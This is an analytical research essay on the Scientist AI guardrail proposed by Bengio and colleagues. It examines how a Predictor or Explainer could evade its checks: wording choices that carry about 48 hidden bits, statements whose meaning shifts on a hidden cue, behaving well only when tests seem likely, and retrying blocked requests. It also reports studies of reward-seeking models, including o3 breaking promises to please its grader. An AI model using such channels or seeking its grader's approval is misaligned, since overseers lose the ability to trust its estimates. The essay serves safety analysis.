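*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the field is wrong to treat all leakage as a fault. Real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. With only 22 concepts for the birds, a model designed to prevent leakage identified 47.6 percent of the species, while a model with 500 additional unnamed components identified 73.3 percent. The larger model was also trained to answer correctly when every concept was set to its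 true value, so human corrections still improved its predictions. On average, it shared 4.3 of its five most important inputs for a species with the model designed to prevent leakage.

This is a good argument for a tool that helps someone identify birds, where a partial explanation is better than none, but it is much weaker for a guardrail whose safety depends on people being able to read its theories. The 500 unnamed components raised accuracy by 26 percentage points, so they changed many of the answers, and nobody can say in words what they represent.

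Scientist AI avoids one of the leaks in these experiments because it samples each statement as true or false. A shift of 0.002 in a statement's probability can then change the average answer by at most 0.002, so it can't act as a strong signal the way the tiny differences in "is a 4" did. Sampling doesn't help when the probability moves from 0.1 to 0.9, as it did for the pump. The Predictor also has the original query when it estimates the chance of harm given each statement, so information can reach the answer without passing through any statement.

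### Information in the choice of words

Sampling truth values also leaves the wording of the statements open. In "the backup pump has failed", one could write "standby" for "backup", "pump unit" for "pump", or "is broken" for "has failed" without changing the meaning. These three two-way choices give eight interchangeable phrasings, so choosing one can convey three bits.

An explanation with 16 such statements has 8¹⁶ possible wordings, or about 281 trillion, so the choice of wording can carry 48 bits. Every version makes the same claims, so a reader who checked only the content would notice nothing. If the order of the statements didn't matter, the choice of order could carry another 44 bits.

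These figures are upper limits. A network that chose its words for ordinary reasons would send no message. A code in the Explainer's wording also could not change the result if the Predictor gave the same answers for all eight phrasings.

But a Predictor that is slightly sensitive to wording could be steered without any code. Suppose the most reassuring phrasing of each statement lowers the log-odds of harm by 0.1. One such choice lowers the toy system's estimate from 0.204 to about 0.188. If the effects add up, 16 such choices lower it to about 0.049, and the guardrail allows the action. Designers could prevent much of this by having ordinary code put every statement into a standard wording and order before the Predictor receives it. That works for phrasings someone has listed in advance. If another network did the rewriting, people would have to trust it to preserve the meaning.

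### LawZero's case for stable meanings

LawZero has a serious reply to the pump example. Bengio and colleagues expect a statement to get its meaning from all the evidence it helps explain, which they call semantic anchoring. If the backup pump is broken, that fact may explain an engineer's complaint, a French maintenance report, a flow reading of zero and an order for a replacement. It also conflicts with a claim that the pump is running. If a network used "the backup pump is broken" to mean "someone is likely to check this answer", the sentence would explain none of these records.

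A different meaning therefore loses posterior weight. Suppose 1,000 records depend on whether pumps are broken, and the ordinary meaning gives each record a probability of 0.9, while the substitute meaning gives it 0.5. The substitute then needs about 0.85 extra bits per record, or 850 bits in all, which divides its posterior weight by about 2⁸⁵⁰.

The argument relies on two assumptions. The first is that the causal models with the most posterior weight will explain what people say mainly through facts about the world. Bengio and colleagues defend this by noting that facts usually cause beliefs, and that a single fact can explain many people's claims. The second is that, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor won't confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that skill with language doesn't guarantee this, and they say developers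 should test both assumptions.

One of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments gives the idea some support. For part of the training signal, it overwrote 22 neurons in an ordinary network with the true values of 22 concepts. The neurons came to predict the concepts without being trained to, with an average score of 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5. The way a network uses a component can therefore give the component much of its intended meaning, though far from all of it here.

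The concept experiments are also a somewhat unfair comparison for LawZero. Their concepts had labels but no paraphrases, translations or contradictions to constrain their meanings. When a concept model has no concept for some useful information, it has to encode it in another concept, whereas the Explainer can propose a new statement. This should remove much of the incentive for leakage.

Anchoring is weaker against a meaning that changes only in rare circumstances. Suppose "the backup pump is broken" has its ordinary meaning in every past record but a different one when a certain type of AI agent makes a request. This interpretation fits the records perfectly. The correct posterior would give it little weight, as it does other theories with exceptions, but the network only approximates that posterior. Training can correct the exception only if some training questions reveal it.

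Bengio and colleagues also want the Predictor to represent ambiguity in a statement's meaning as uncertainty, which should make the guardrail more cautious. If two readings of the pump sentence were equally likely and gave harm probabilities of 0.30 and 0.03, the estimate would be 0.165, and the guardrail would block the action. This works only if the Predictor detects the ambiguity.

They argue that dangerous errors are rare, and they extend this to mistakes about meaning, since an isolated mistake is unlikely to cause serious harm. But words recur, so a single shift in the meaning of "broken" could affect thousands of safety questions, as one learned bias could. This repetition also gives testers more chances to notice the shift, so how much the repetition helps or hurts depends on the tests.

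### What the proposed tests would find

Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests. Developers could inspect the Explainer's statements and compare the probability the Predictor gives a claim with the probability it gives to someone having made that claim. For example, it should give a high probability to "someone wrote that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" and a low one to the claim itself. Developers could also change one detail of a query at a time, rephrase or translate the query, and check that the Predictor doesn't give high probabilities to two contradictory statements. Other tests would cover subjects in which the training data contains mostly people's claims and few direct observations.

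| How the network uses a sentence | Most useful test | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| It means something unrelated in every context | Comparison with measurements | High |
| It means "people say this", not "this is true" | Widely repeated falsehoods | High where testers know the truth |
| Its effect depends on the phrasing | Paraphrases and translations | High if testers combine the effects |
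| Its meaning changes in response to a hidden cue | Changing the cue while the evidence stays the same | Low unless testers suspect the cue |
| It concerns someone's private intentions | Indirect evidence only | Often low |

These ratings are our judgment, since nobody has yet published results of these tests on a Scientist AI. If testers reworded one statement at a time, the toy system's estimate would move by less than two percentage points, and they might dismiss the change as noise. They could instead use 128 queries to find the most reassuring wording of each of the 16 statements, then test all 16 together.

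Consistency tests, like the coherence requirement, can miss errors that are consistent with each other. In the pump example, when a check is unlikely, the network could give probability 0.1 to the English sentence, 0.1 to its French translation and 0.9 to "the backup pump is working". These answers are consistent, but all of them would be wrong if the pump were broken. To find the problem, testers would need to know the pump's condition and vary the chance of a check.

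A network that used the ordinary meaning whenever a check seemed likely would be even harder to catch, because it would behave well during tests. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current AI systems can sometimes detect when people are evaluating them. To address this, they propose consequence invariance, which should remove any incentive for the Predictor to treat evaluations differently. That makes the network less likely to respond to signs of a test, but it doesn't help testers detect a network that does.

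Intentions are the most worrying case for a guardrail. "This agent plans to deceive its operators" may be the most important statement in a safety assessment, but no instrument can measure whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues class intentions and beliefs as unobservable, so the system can only infer them from other evidence. Testers could instruct an agent to deceive and try the Predictor on it, but they couldn't be sure that the Predictor used the sentence in the same way for an agent whose plans nobody knew.

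### Knowledge that has no words

All of these tests apply to statements, but a network may also have learned things that no statement expresses. AI safety researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the general problem of getting a model to report what it represents internally when training can directly check its reports only against the available data. Scientist AI reduces this problem by letting people ask about unobserved facts in the same language it uses for observed ones.

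Bengio and colleagues concede that this isn't a full solution, because the Predictor could contain beliefs that can't be put into words and so would never appear in the Explainer's statements. They don't think their safety argument requires a full solution. In their view, a hidden process that used such beliefs to cause harm would still have to show signs of agency in its explanations or make the kind of coordinated errors they expect to be rare. For these beliefs, then, the argument depends on coordinated errors being rare, and the readability of the theories adds little protection.

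Requiring every answer to depend only on readable statements would close this gap, but the concept experiments suggest it could greatly reduce accuracy. On the birds, the model without leakage was 26 percentage points less accurate than the model with unnamed components. A guardrail with the same restriction might miss a danger that a less readable network would have detected.

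## Whether selective proposing and scoring amounts to agency

Ordinary flaws in training can produce missing theories, biased likelihoods and sentences with shifted meanings. When such a flaw lowers a harm estimate, people can measure it and correct for it. If a goal in the network lowers the estimate, correcting one error may not help, because a different error could lead to the same outcome. Testers need many answers to tell a flaw from a goal, and knowing how a network trained only to predict could acquire a goal also helps.

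### What errors, biases and goals predict

Random errors don't depend on what a question is about, so they mostly cancel out. A stable bias depends on some feature of the question, such as a long causal chain or a mention of computing power, regardless of what people do with the answer. Goal-directed errors depend on what the answer will cause. Bengio and colleagues describe the statistical sign of intention similarly, as reliably producing an outcome that behavior not aimed at it would almost never produce.

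A tester can distinguish a bias from a goal by changing how people will use an answer. Suppose the correct harm estimate is 0.204 in every case below, and the suspected goal is to get more computing power for a certain AI agent.

| What the estimate decides | Random error | Stable bias | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low estimate lets the agent gain computing power | Scattered around 0.204 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
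| A low estimate lets operators take computing power away | Scattered around 0.204 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| A high estimate lets the agent gain computing power | Scattered around 0.204 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The last case might arise if a team that studies accidents gave the agent extra computing power only for actions that looked dangerous. The biased network gives the same answer as before, while the network with a goal reverses its error.

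The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers, only that the two questions in a pair should have the same one. If random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a goal shifts each estimate by 0.02 toward the favored outcome, the two answers in a pair will differ by 0.04 on average. Over a hundred pairs, that difference would be almost three standard errors from zero. But the tester has to guess which outcome the network favors, and the network needs information about how people will use its answer.

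The test can also miss a goal that shaped the network earlier. If the network did its planning during training and kept only a fixed habit, it would give the answers in the "stable bias" column. This makes little difference to the guardrail, because an estimate of 0.05 lets the agent gain computing power in either case.

LawZero's account sets a lower threshold for agency than this test does. Under that account, a scorer that consistently favors "harmless" would count as having a preference, like the image classifier with double weight on one class. But this preference is about answers, and the scorer does nothing to protect it. Displaced agency also requires errors that depend on what happens in the world.

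### Where a goal could come from

Training can produce a network that pursues something other than what it was trained for. Evan Hubinger and colleagues analyzed this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A learning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for parameters that score well. The network it finds usually isn't an optimizer; an image classifier, for example, doesn't search for anything. But some networks may run a search of their own, and Hubinger and colleagues call these mesa-optimizers. A mesa-optimizer may not share the learning algorithm's safety properties, because the two can have different objectives.

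The objectives can differ without any sign of it in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. Both behaviors earn the reward as long as the coin is on the right.

The proposer is an obvious place to look for learned optimization, because it searches. A GFlowNet proposer is a policy in the reinforcement learning sense, a rule for choosing the next action. In the network that Deleu and colleagues built, each action added an arrow to a causal graph, and the finished graph received a score. Such a proposer favors some theories over others, much as a chess engine favors some positions over others.

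Preferring some theories to others doesn't by itself give a network goals about the world. If a formula computes the score from a fixed dataset, nothing that happens outside the computer can raise the score. Training would therefore not favor a proposer that wanted to influence its users, but it wouldn't select against one either if that proposer built the same theories during training as one without that aim.

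A proposer also needs some knowledge of the world to have a goal about it. A network that arranges arrows among 11 proteins has no variable for its users or for what they do with its graphs. The Explainer does, because it has to suggest statements about people, companies and AI systems. A network with that knowledge could represent a goal about the world, but the knowledge is not evidence that it has one.

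Bengio and colleagues think that training a model to continue human text plausibly leads it to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. They propose recording text as claims that people made, partly to prevent this. They also suggest starting the Predictor from an existing language model only for experiments. A developer who did so for a real product because it was cheaper might carry over whatever drives the language model had learned.

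Bengio and colleagues consider the possibility of a learned optimizer inside the Predictor. They argue that harmful answers must form a coordinated pattern, whether they come from an inner search, approximation error or an overweighted theory about a hidden agent. The safety argument then requires both that training doesn't select for such patterns and that they are rare to begin with.

### What consequence invariance forbids

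The first of these depends on consequence invariance. Informally, this means that the real, predicted or desired effects of releasing a network's answers may not influence the loss, the parameter updates or the choice among checkpoints (saved versions of the network). This rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a network for what its answers bring about, as well as some practices that look harmless.

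Two checkpoints could forecast bank failures in two similar countries, each with 100 weak banks, half of which would fail without any alarm. The first checkpoint gives every bank a 50 percent chance of failure, and 50 fail. The second gives every bank a 95 percent chance, which starts bank runs, and 95 fail. Both are well calibrated, but the second has a lower average loss, 0.20 nats per bank against 0.69. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the lower loss would keep the one whose forecasts caused 45 more failures. On old records that no forecast had influenced, in which half the banks failed, the second checkpoint would have a loss of 1.52 and the developer would reject it.

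Consequence invariance still allows the Predictor to learn about consequences. Training may penalize it for misjudging how much harm an answer would cause, but not for causing the harm. The Scaffold may use the Predictor's harm estimates to withhold answers. Later observations, including the effects of earlier answers, may also enter the dataset for a new training run.

That last permission leaves an indirect path from answers to training, because this year's forecasts affect what people do and write, which affects next year's data. Within a single series of Predictors, no step in training rewards having changed the data. But if a company ran several such series and ended the ones that did worse in use, it would again be selecting for consequences, now among whole projects. The guarantee would hold only if the ban covered such decisions as well as the training code.

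Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance formally. The definition considers swaps of possible futures that leave the past unchanged and are neutral under the prior, such as exchanging heads and tails in every future coin toss. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if every such swap leaves its answers unchanged once the questions are relabeled to match, and a training process is consequence-invariant if it treats every Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike.

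Their example is a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. If a released forecast puts the chance of a rise between 25 and 75 percent, that forecast becomes the true probability. A Predictor could therefore hold the number near 10 by forecasting 75 percent whenever it is lower and 25 percent whenever it is higher, and every forecast would be accurate.

The definition requires the forecast of a rise at 5 to equal the forecast of a fall at −5, because each becomes the other when up and down are swapped. The Predictor that steers toward 10 fails this test, since it gives 75 percent for the first and 25 percent for the second. Bengio and colleagues point out that a Predictor that steers toward zero passes, because it gives 25 percent for both. A Predictor that pushes the number away from zero in both directions would also pass, with 75 percent for both. The definition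 prevents a preference between two mirrored outcomes, but allows a preference for the middle or for the extremes.

The requirement on training is weaker still, because it applies to the process and not to the Predictor it produces. Bengio and colleagues don't require the Predictor to be invariant at every stage, since a newly initialized network almost certainly won't be. If the starting distribution is symmetric, invariant training is as likely to produce a network that favors 10 as one that favors −10, and a particular run could produce either.

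Symmetry alone doesn't make a harm unlikely when many interchangeable agents could benefit from it. If a thousand similar AI agents could each gain control of a company's computers, symmetry makes a Predictor that favors one of them no more likely than a Predictor that favors any other. But the company wants to avoid a Predictor that favors some agent, whichever one it is, and the argument limits that chance only if harmful patterns are rare.

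### How the safety bound works

The theorem that combines the two parts of the argument says that the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R, or C_bad × R_shell in the paper's notation. The derivation takes five steps:

1. Designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and a limit on how far the system may raise its log-odds.
2. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing the answers that pass its guardrail would raise those log-odds beyond the limit, compared with withholding every answer. The calculation uses the true posterior.
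3. The possible Predictors are sorted into narrow bands by training loss. R is the largest dangerous share in any band before training.
4. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band, at any point in training.
5. After training, the dangerous share in each band is then at most C × R. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't be higher.

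With two bands, the arithmetic might look like this.

| | High loss | Low loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous share before training | 2 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Dangerous share after training | 6 in a million | 5 in a million |
| Factor | 3 | 5 |
| Share of training runs that end in the band | 10% | 90% |

The overall probability is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 5, or 5.1 in a million. R is 2 in a million and C is 5, so the bound is 10 in a million. It is looser than the exact answer because R and C come from different bands.

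The guardrail makes it harder for the Predictor to cause harm. A dangerous answer gets past the guardrail only if the Predictor, which supplies its harm estimates, also underestimates the harm of releasing that answer. For the harms that Bengio and colleagues have in mind, the Predictor would have to give such an answer and underestimate its harm many times.

They also have to assume that the guardrail would work if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, but checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that raises the log-odds of a disaster by less than 0.02, and the system releases 500 answers that each raise them by 0.01. If the increases add up, the probability of the disaster would rise from 0.1 percent to about 13 percent. Bengio and colleagues suggest sharing a fixed risk budget among all releases, but leave the details to later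 work.

The theorem uses the posterior to determine which Predictors are dangerous, so it also doesn't cover hazards for which the data provide no evidence. The paper's claim covers only misalignment that arises in the Predictor, not honest mistakes, misuse or interactions among several Predictors.

The theorem requires only that C be finite. If training multiplied the dangerous share by 200,000 in the example above, the theorem would still hold, but the bound would be 40 percent. The bound therefore depends on the sizes of C and R, and R is hard to measure because, in a low-loss band, it describes randomly initialized networks that happen to be accurate already. The chance that random guesses answer all of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly is about one in 10³⁰¹, so nobody will find such networks by generating random ones.

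Bengio and colleagues propose comparing many random initializations and training runs, and searching for dangerous Predictors in the bands where training tends to end. They also suggest using methods from statistical physics to sample networks at a chosen loss. But a search that finds no dangerous Predictors supports only a weak claim about how rare they are. If 1,000 independently trained networks included no dangerous ones, that would rule out a rate above about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a trillion with the same confidence would take about three trillion networks.

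Developers who doubt the claims about C and R can rely on a simpler result. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior's guardrail is adequate, the Predictor's eventually will be too. This result does not cover a network that stops training early, as every real network does.

### What the bound assumes about the proposer

Because the theorem covers the Predictor and the Explainer together, the Explainer's training has to meet the same conditions as the Predictor's. Rewarding the Explainer for statements that users found convincing would violate consequence invariance, even if the Predictor's loss never changed. Harmful combinations of the two must also be rare, including those in which an unbiased Predictor makes scattered errors and the Explainer selects among them. LawZero's claim that the generator may be self-serving relies on the estimator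 correcting it. The theorem doesn't show that the estimator will do so, because it counts uncorrected cases as dangerous Predictors and assumes they are rare.

A rule for the Explainer's training could close part of this gap, for example by allowing rewards only for bringing the combined answer closer to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues propose something like this for learned components that choose which tools to call. They would judge those components' success by a lower training loss, not by an effect in the world.

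### Twenty errors with one cause

The paper's chatbot calculation assumed independent errors, and this assumption matters a great deal. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the Predictor underestimates harm on 20 particular questions, and each error has a probability of 0.1. If the errors are independent, the probability of all 20 is 10⁻²⁰.

Now suppose that one Predictor in a thousand has a general tendency to underrate harm, which gives it a 0.9 chance of making each error. Such a Predictor makes all 20 errors about 12 percent of the time. The overall probability is then about 1.2 in 10,000, more than 10¹⁵ times higher.

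Counting errors one or two at a time would barely reveal the difference. If the other Predictors make each error slightly less often, the average rate stays at 10 percent, and the rate at which two particular errors occur together rises only from 1 percent to about 1.06 percent. Estimates of R based on the rates of single errors could therefore be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

However, a shared tendency is easier to find in an individual network. On 20 harm questions with known answers, an ordinary Predictor would make about two of these errors and a biased one about 18. Developers could reject the biased Predictor before release without knowing anything about R. The argument from rarity matters most for tendencies that appear only on questions nobody can check, such as those about unprecedented actions or an agent's private intentions.

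Bengio and colleagues don't rely on independence in the detailed version of their argument, which uses geometry. Each question is a dimension, and Predictors with the same loss lie at about the same distance from the posterior but in different directions. A dangerous Predictor has an unusually large share of its squared error on the questions that matter for the harm. In the simplest case, where all directions are equally likely, the fraction of Predictors with a share of at least v is no more than

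exp(−(d/2) × D), where D = v ln(v/s) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − s)).

Here d is the number of dimensions and s is the average share. With 10,000 dimensions, 20 of which concern the harm, s is 0.002. If danger requires a share of 0.05, D is about 0.114, and fewer than one Predictor in 10²⁴⁷ is dangerous.

The result depends heavily on treating the answers as separate dimensions. Networks reuse the same parameters for many questions, so their errors may vary in far fewer independent ways than there are answers. Suppose there are only 100 such ways, and one of them is the shared tendency discussed earlier, which lowers all 20 harm estimates together. Then d is 100 and s is 0.01, and the same formula gives a limit of about 13 percent.

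The result also weakens if harmful errors add little to the training loss. If errors on the 20 questions added only a twenty-fifth as much to the loss as other errors, nearly half of the Predictors in the first example would have errors large enough to be dangerous. Requiring all 20 errors to be in the reassuring direction would reduce this to about one in 2.3 million, which is still far higher than one in 10²⁴⁷. LawZero's minimum weight for safety questions should make it less likely that harmful errors add so little to the loss.

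The full bound also allows for the number of different harmful patterns, any tilt in the starting distribution and accidental help from training. The starting point may be favorable, since a network initialized to give answers near 0.5 starts far from making a dangerous mistake, if that means giving a harm a probability below some small threshold. Training then has to lower the estimates for the many harmless actions. If the network learns this as one broad adjustment, it may also lower the estimates for some harmful ones. The advantage applies only to guardrails with a plain threshold. The 2026 guardrail compares the probability of harm with and without the release, so it would let everything through if the network gave about 0.5 for both.

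### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Nobody has measured C for a Scientist AI, but experiments on other systems show how training can make an unrewarded trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulated policy that was rewarded for the quality of its actions, which also had a second trait that the reward ignored. Training made this trait more common when it was positively correlated with quality and rarer when the correlation was negative. Both changes closely matched the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. If none of the available actions had the trait, training couldn't produce it.

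This is how consequence-invariant training might favor dangerous networks by accident. A modest correlation can have a large effect if it persists. In a simple model of selection, a trait that starts in one network in a million and has a 10 percent advantage per round reaches half of the population after 145 rounds. If the trait helps networks reach a low loss, some of this increase would appear in R instead of C, because the trait would already be common among low-loss networks, but the bound would be large either way.

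Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research (an AI safety organization) and OpenAI looked for reward-seeking, a worrying trait, in real models. A reward-seeker adapts its behavior to what it believes its grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that shares their aims.

To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the models believed by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. As in the table of errors, biases and goals, this comparison keeps the task fixed and changes the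 consequences of each choice.

Describing only the grader's preference didn't work in early trials. Models inferred that other authorities wanted the same thing, so a change in behavior could have meant they were trying to please users rather than the grader. Giving two authorities conflicting preferences solved this. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each of three test models had learned to please.

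Højmark and colleagues then tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on style, such as which quotation marks to use. Results for other pairs of authorities, such as users and leadership, changed relatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

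This is good evidence that training on a score can teach a model to track whatever produces the score, but the result may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested.

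Variety in training may explain part of the difference between models. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model in which seeking reward competes with habits that earn reward only in particular tasks. Because reward-seeking works in every task, it can start out very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting share multiplies the diversity required by a roughly fixed factor. In the toy model, a starting share of 10⁻²⁰ would therefore give far more protection than one of 10⁻⁴, so it matters a great deal whether harmful errors are independent or share a cause.

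Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* studies other ways a model's traits before reinforcement learning can affect the outcome, including cases where traits that are already common grow fastest. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Similar measurements of an Explainer could help replace guesses about C with estimates.

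### How far the evidence applies to a proposer

A proposer scored by an exact formula has little in common with o3. The formula has no preferences to infer, and a network that only builds causal graphs has no beliefs about graders. A GFlowNet also learns to produce theories in proportion to their scores, which pushes it less toward a single high-scoring trait than learning to maximize the score would.

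Selective proposing and scoring resembles agency more closely when a neural network does the scoring. A proposer can then get high scores by learning what the scorer overrates, which is a simple form of reward-seeking. The resemblance is stronger still for an Explainer that writes in ordinary language and learns from text about how people train AI systems, because it could come to represent the scorer as something that judges its proposals.

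Consequence invariance wouldn't necessarily prevent this. The rule allows a grader that compares a mathematical answer with a fixed key, because the grader doesn't depend on anything that happens after release. But a model might still learn to work out what the key contains instead of solving the problem. The reward in o3's coding tasks often depended on passing tests, and the experiments don't show whether scoring against fixed data would have had the same effect.

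Readable explanations might not reveal reward-seeking either. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Similarly, an Explainer could make statements only about pumps and pressures but choose among them based on the scorer.

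A reward-seeking proposer wouldn't necessarily have a goal about the world. It might do no more than produce theories that score well, which would be good theories if the scorer were accurate. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification, but their test doesn't tell the two apart. Only the second kind has a reason to behave differently once the scorer can no longer affect it, but the first kind is also unpredictable then because it has no score to follow.

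Developers could adapt the test to a proposer by training two copies of an Explainer on documents that differ only in which kinds of statement they say the scorer favors, while keeping the evidence and the real scorer the same. If the Explainer is neutral, both copies should propose the same statements. If the proposals shifted to match the documents, the Explainer would be choosing them based on what it had learned about its scorer. A second comparison, using documents that differ in what they say people would do with the answer, would test whether the Explainer has a goal about the world.

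## Which components a restriction must cover

A restriction protects a class of questions if the components it leaves free can't change a safety-relevant answer by more than a stated margin, whatever they do. A component stops being free when people fix its behavior with a formula or with code they can read, or when a check limits its effect on the answer.

A guardrail's dangerous errors are those that underestimate the probability of harm. Let a*(q) be the correct posterior answer to question q, and let a(q, f) be the answer when the free components have behavior f. The margin is the largest value of a*(q) − a(q, f) over all questions q in the class and all possible f.

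Designers who know the margin can subtract it from the threshold. If the threshold is 0.10 and the margin is 0.03, a guardrail that blocks every action with an estimated harm probability above 0.07 will stop every action whose correct harm probability exceeds 0.10. It will also stop some acceptable actions, and with a margin of 0.10 or more it would have to block almost everything.

The margin must hold for all the free components together. Small random errors in a scorer have little effect on the answer if the statements are fixed in advance, but an Explainer that picks the lowest of a hundred slightly wrong estimates can lower the answer by 0.075.

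### What each component can do

| Component | What it can do if left free | What would remove the freedom | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory format | Admit agents or unreadable blocks of parameters | Code that enforces narrow rules | Excludes some true theories |
| Prior | Favor theories through the language that measures their length | A language chosen before anyone sees the data | Other reasonable languages give other answers |
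| Proposer | Omit theories, or supply one theory in many versions | A complete list of permitted theories | Works only for small classes |
| Scorer | Overrate or underrate theories | An exact formula, or code that runs the theory | Excludes theories whose likelihood nobody can calculate |
| Interpreter of theories | Change what a statement refers to | A fixed program interpreter, with sensors that people can inspect | Gives up most natural language |
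| Answering network | Report a number other than the weighted average | Ordinary code that computes the average | Every theory must give a prediction for every question |
| Training and checkpoint selection | Favor networks for the effects of their answers | Updates and choices that use only fixed data | Gives up feedback from real use |
| Data preparation | Record claims as facts, or drop records | Fixed conversion rules and human spot checks | Takes labor and loses ambiguous material |
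| Release code | Change thresholds, retry blocked requests or ask an easier question | Short, audited code with a fixed number of tries | Causes more refusals |

Some rows that look minor can determine whether the guardrail allows an action. In the toy system's language, theory C is two bits longer than A and B. If a different language made C five bits longer than A and B, its relative prior would be 1/32, and the harm estimate would fall from 0.204 to about 0.056. The guardrail would then allow the action even if every network worked perfectly.

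One badly recorded sentence can have a similar effect. Suppose an engineer wrote that a certain failure is impossible, and this claim has a probability of 0.01 under theory C and 1 under A and B. If the system records the claim as a fact, C loses 99 percent of its weight relative to A and B, and the estimate falls to about 0.032. If the system records only that an engineer wrote it, C can explain the sentence as a mistake. The estimate is then 0.175, if the probability of the engineer writing the sentence is 0.8 under C and 1 under A and B.

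In 2026, Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for converting text into attributed claims but did not give a finished algorithm. A developer who used another network for this conversion would add an unrestricted component at the start of the process.

The release code is easier to inspect, but a reader has to check how it behaves over repeated use. When the toy system samples ten truth values for "theory C is right", about 11 percent of the time none of them is true, and the system lets the action through. Code that tried a request up to ten times would release the action about 68 percent of the time.

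### Which combinations work

The table shows the lowest answer that the remaining free components could produce in the toy system, assuming the prior, data and release code are sound.

| What the designers control | What stays free | Lowest harm estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The format | Proposer, scorer and answering network | 0.010 |
| The format and exact scores, with every theory listed | Nothing that affects the answer | 0.204 |
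| The format and exact scores | Proposer | 0.010 |
| Coherence of a neural scorer, with averaging over true and false | Explainer and the scorer's shared biases | 0.204 minus both kinds of error |

Restricting only the theory format fails because the weights on the theories can move the answer anywhere between their lowest and highest predictions. Scoring a complete list of theories exactly solves this problem. It also removes the need for a proposing network, because ordinary code supplies every theory. But the list soon becomes too long to score. At a billion causal graphs per second, scoring every graph with ten variables would take more than 120 years.

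Exact scores without the complete list don't raise the lowest possible answer, because the proposer can still supply only A.

The fourth row describes LawZero's 2026 design at its best. Suppose that the answers reached through different statements differ from the direct answer by at most e, and that the direct answer is too low by at most b. The margin is then at most b + e. Coherence tests can estimate e but not b, because a scorer can make the same error in every answer.

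### Theories that ordinary code can run

Mathematicians already use systems that combine a free proposer with a fixed scorer. In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, a language model writes short programs, and an "evaluate" function written by people runs and scores them. The system discards programs that fail and puts high-scoring ones into later prompts so the model can improve on them.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used FunSearch to look for cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points on a grid with three values in each dimension, chosen so that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. It also raised a lower bound on the growth rate of the largest cap sets, as the dimension increases, from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

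The search took about a million samples from a language model that often makes mistakes, but the result can be checked without trusting the model. An ordinary computer can quickly test the roughly 22 million triples that the 512 points form.

AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, can rewrite whole files of code. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known result for 38 of the 54 sizes of matrix multiplication researchers tried and improved on it for 14. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

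A more recent result shows that a good check can work even for very large solutions. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the upper bound on this exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. It relies on a theorem that any valid solution to a certain optimization problem gives an upper bound. AlphaEvolve helped improve the program that searched for solutions, each of which contains nearly seven million adjustable numbers.

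A separate program then certified the result. It converted the solution to exact fractions, recalculated every quantity and replaced each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the safe direction. The bound therefore holds even if the optimizer had bugs.

These successes depend on results that stay true when the proposer leaves something out. One valid cap set proves that a set of that size exists, and a proposer that withholds a larger one only makes the result weaker. But a harm estimate is an average over theories, so a missing theory makes it wrong.

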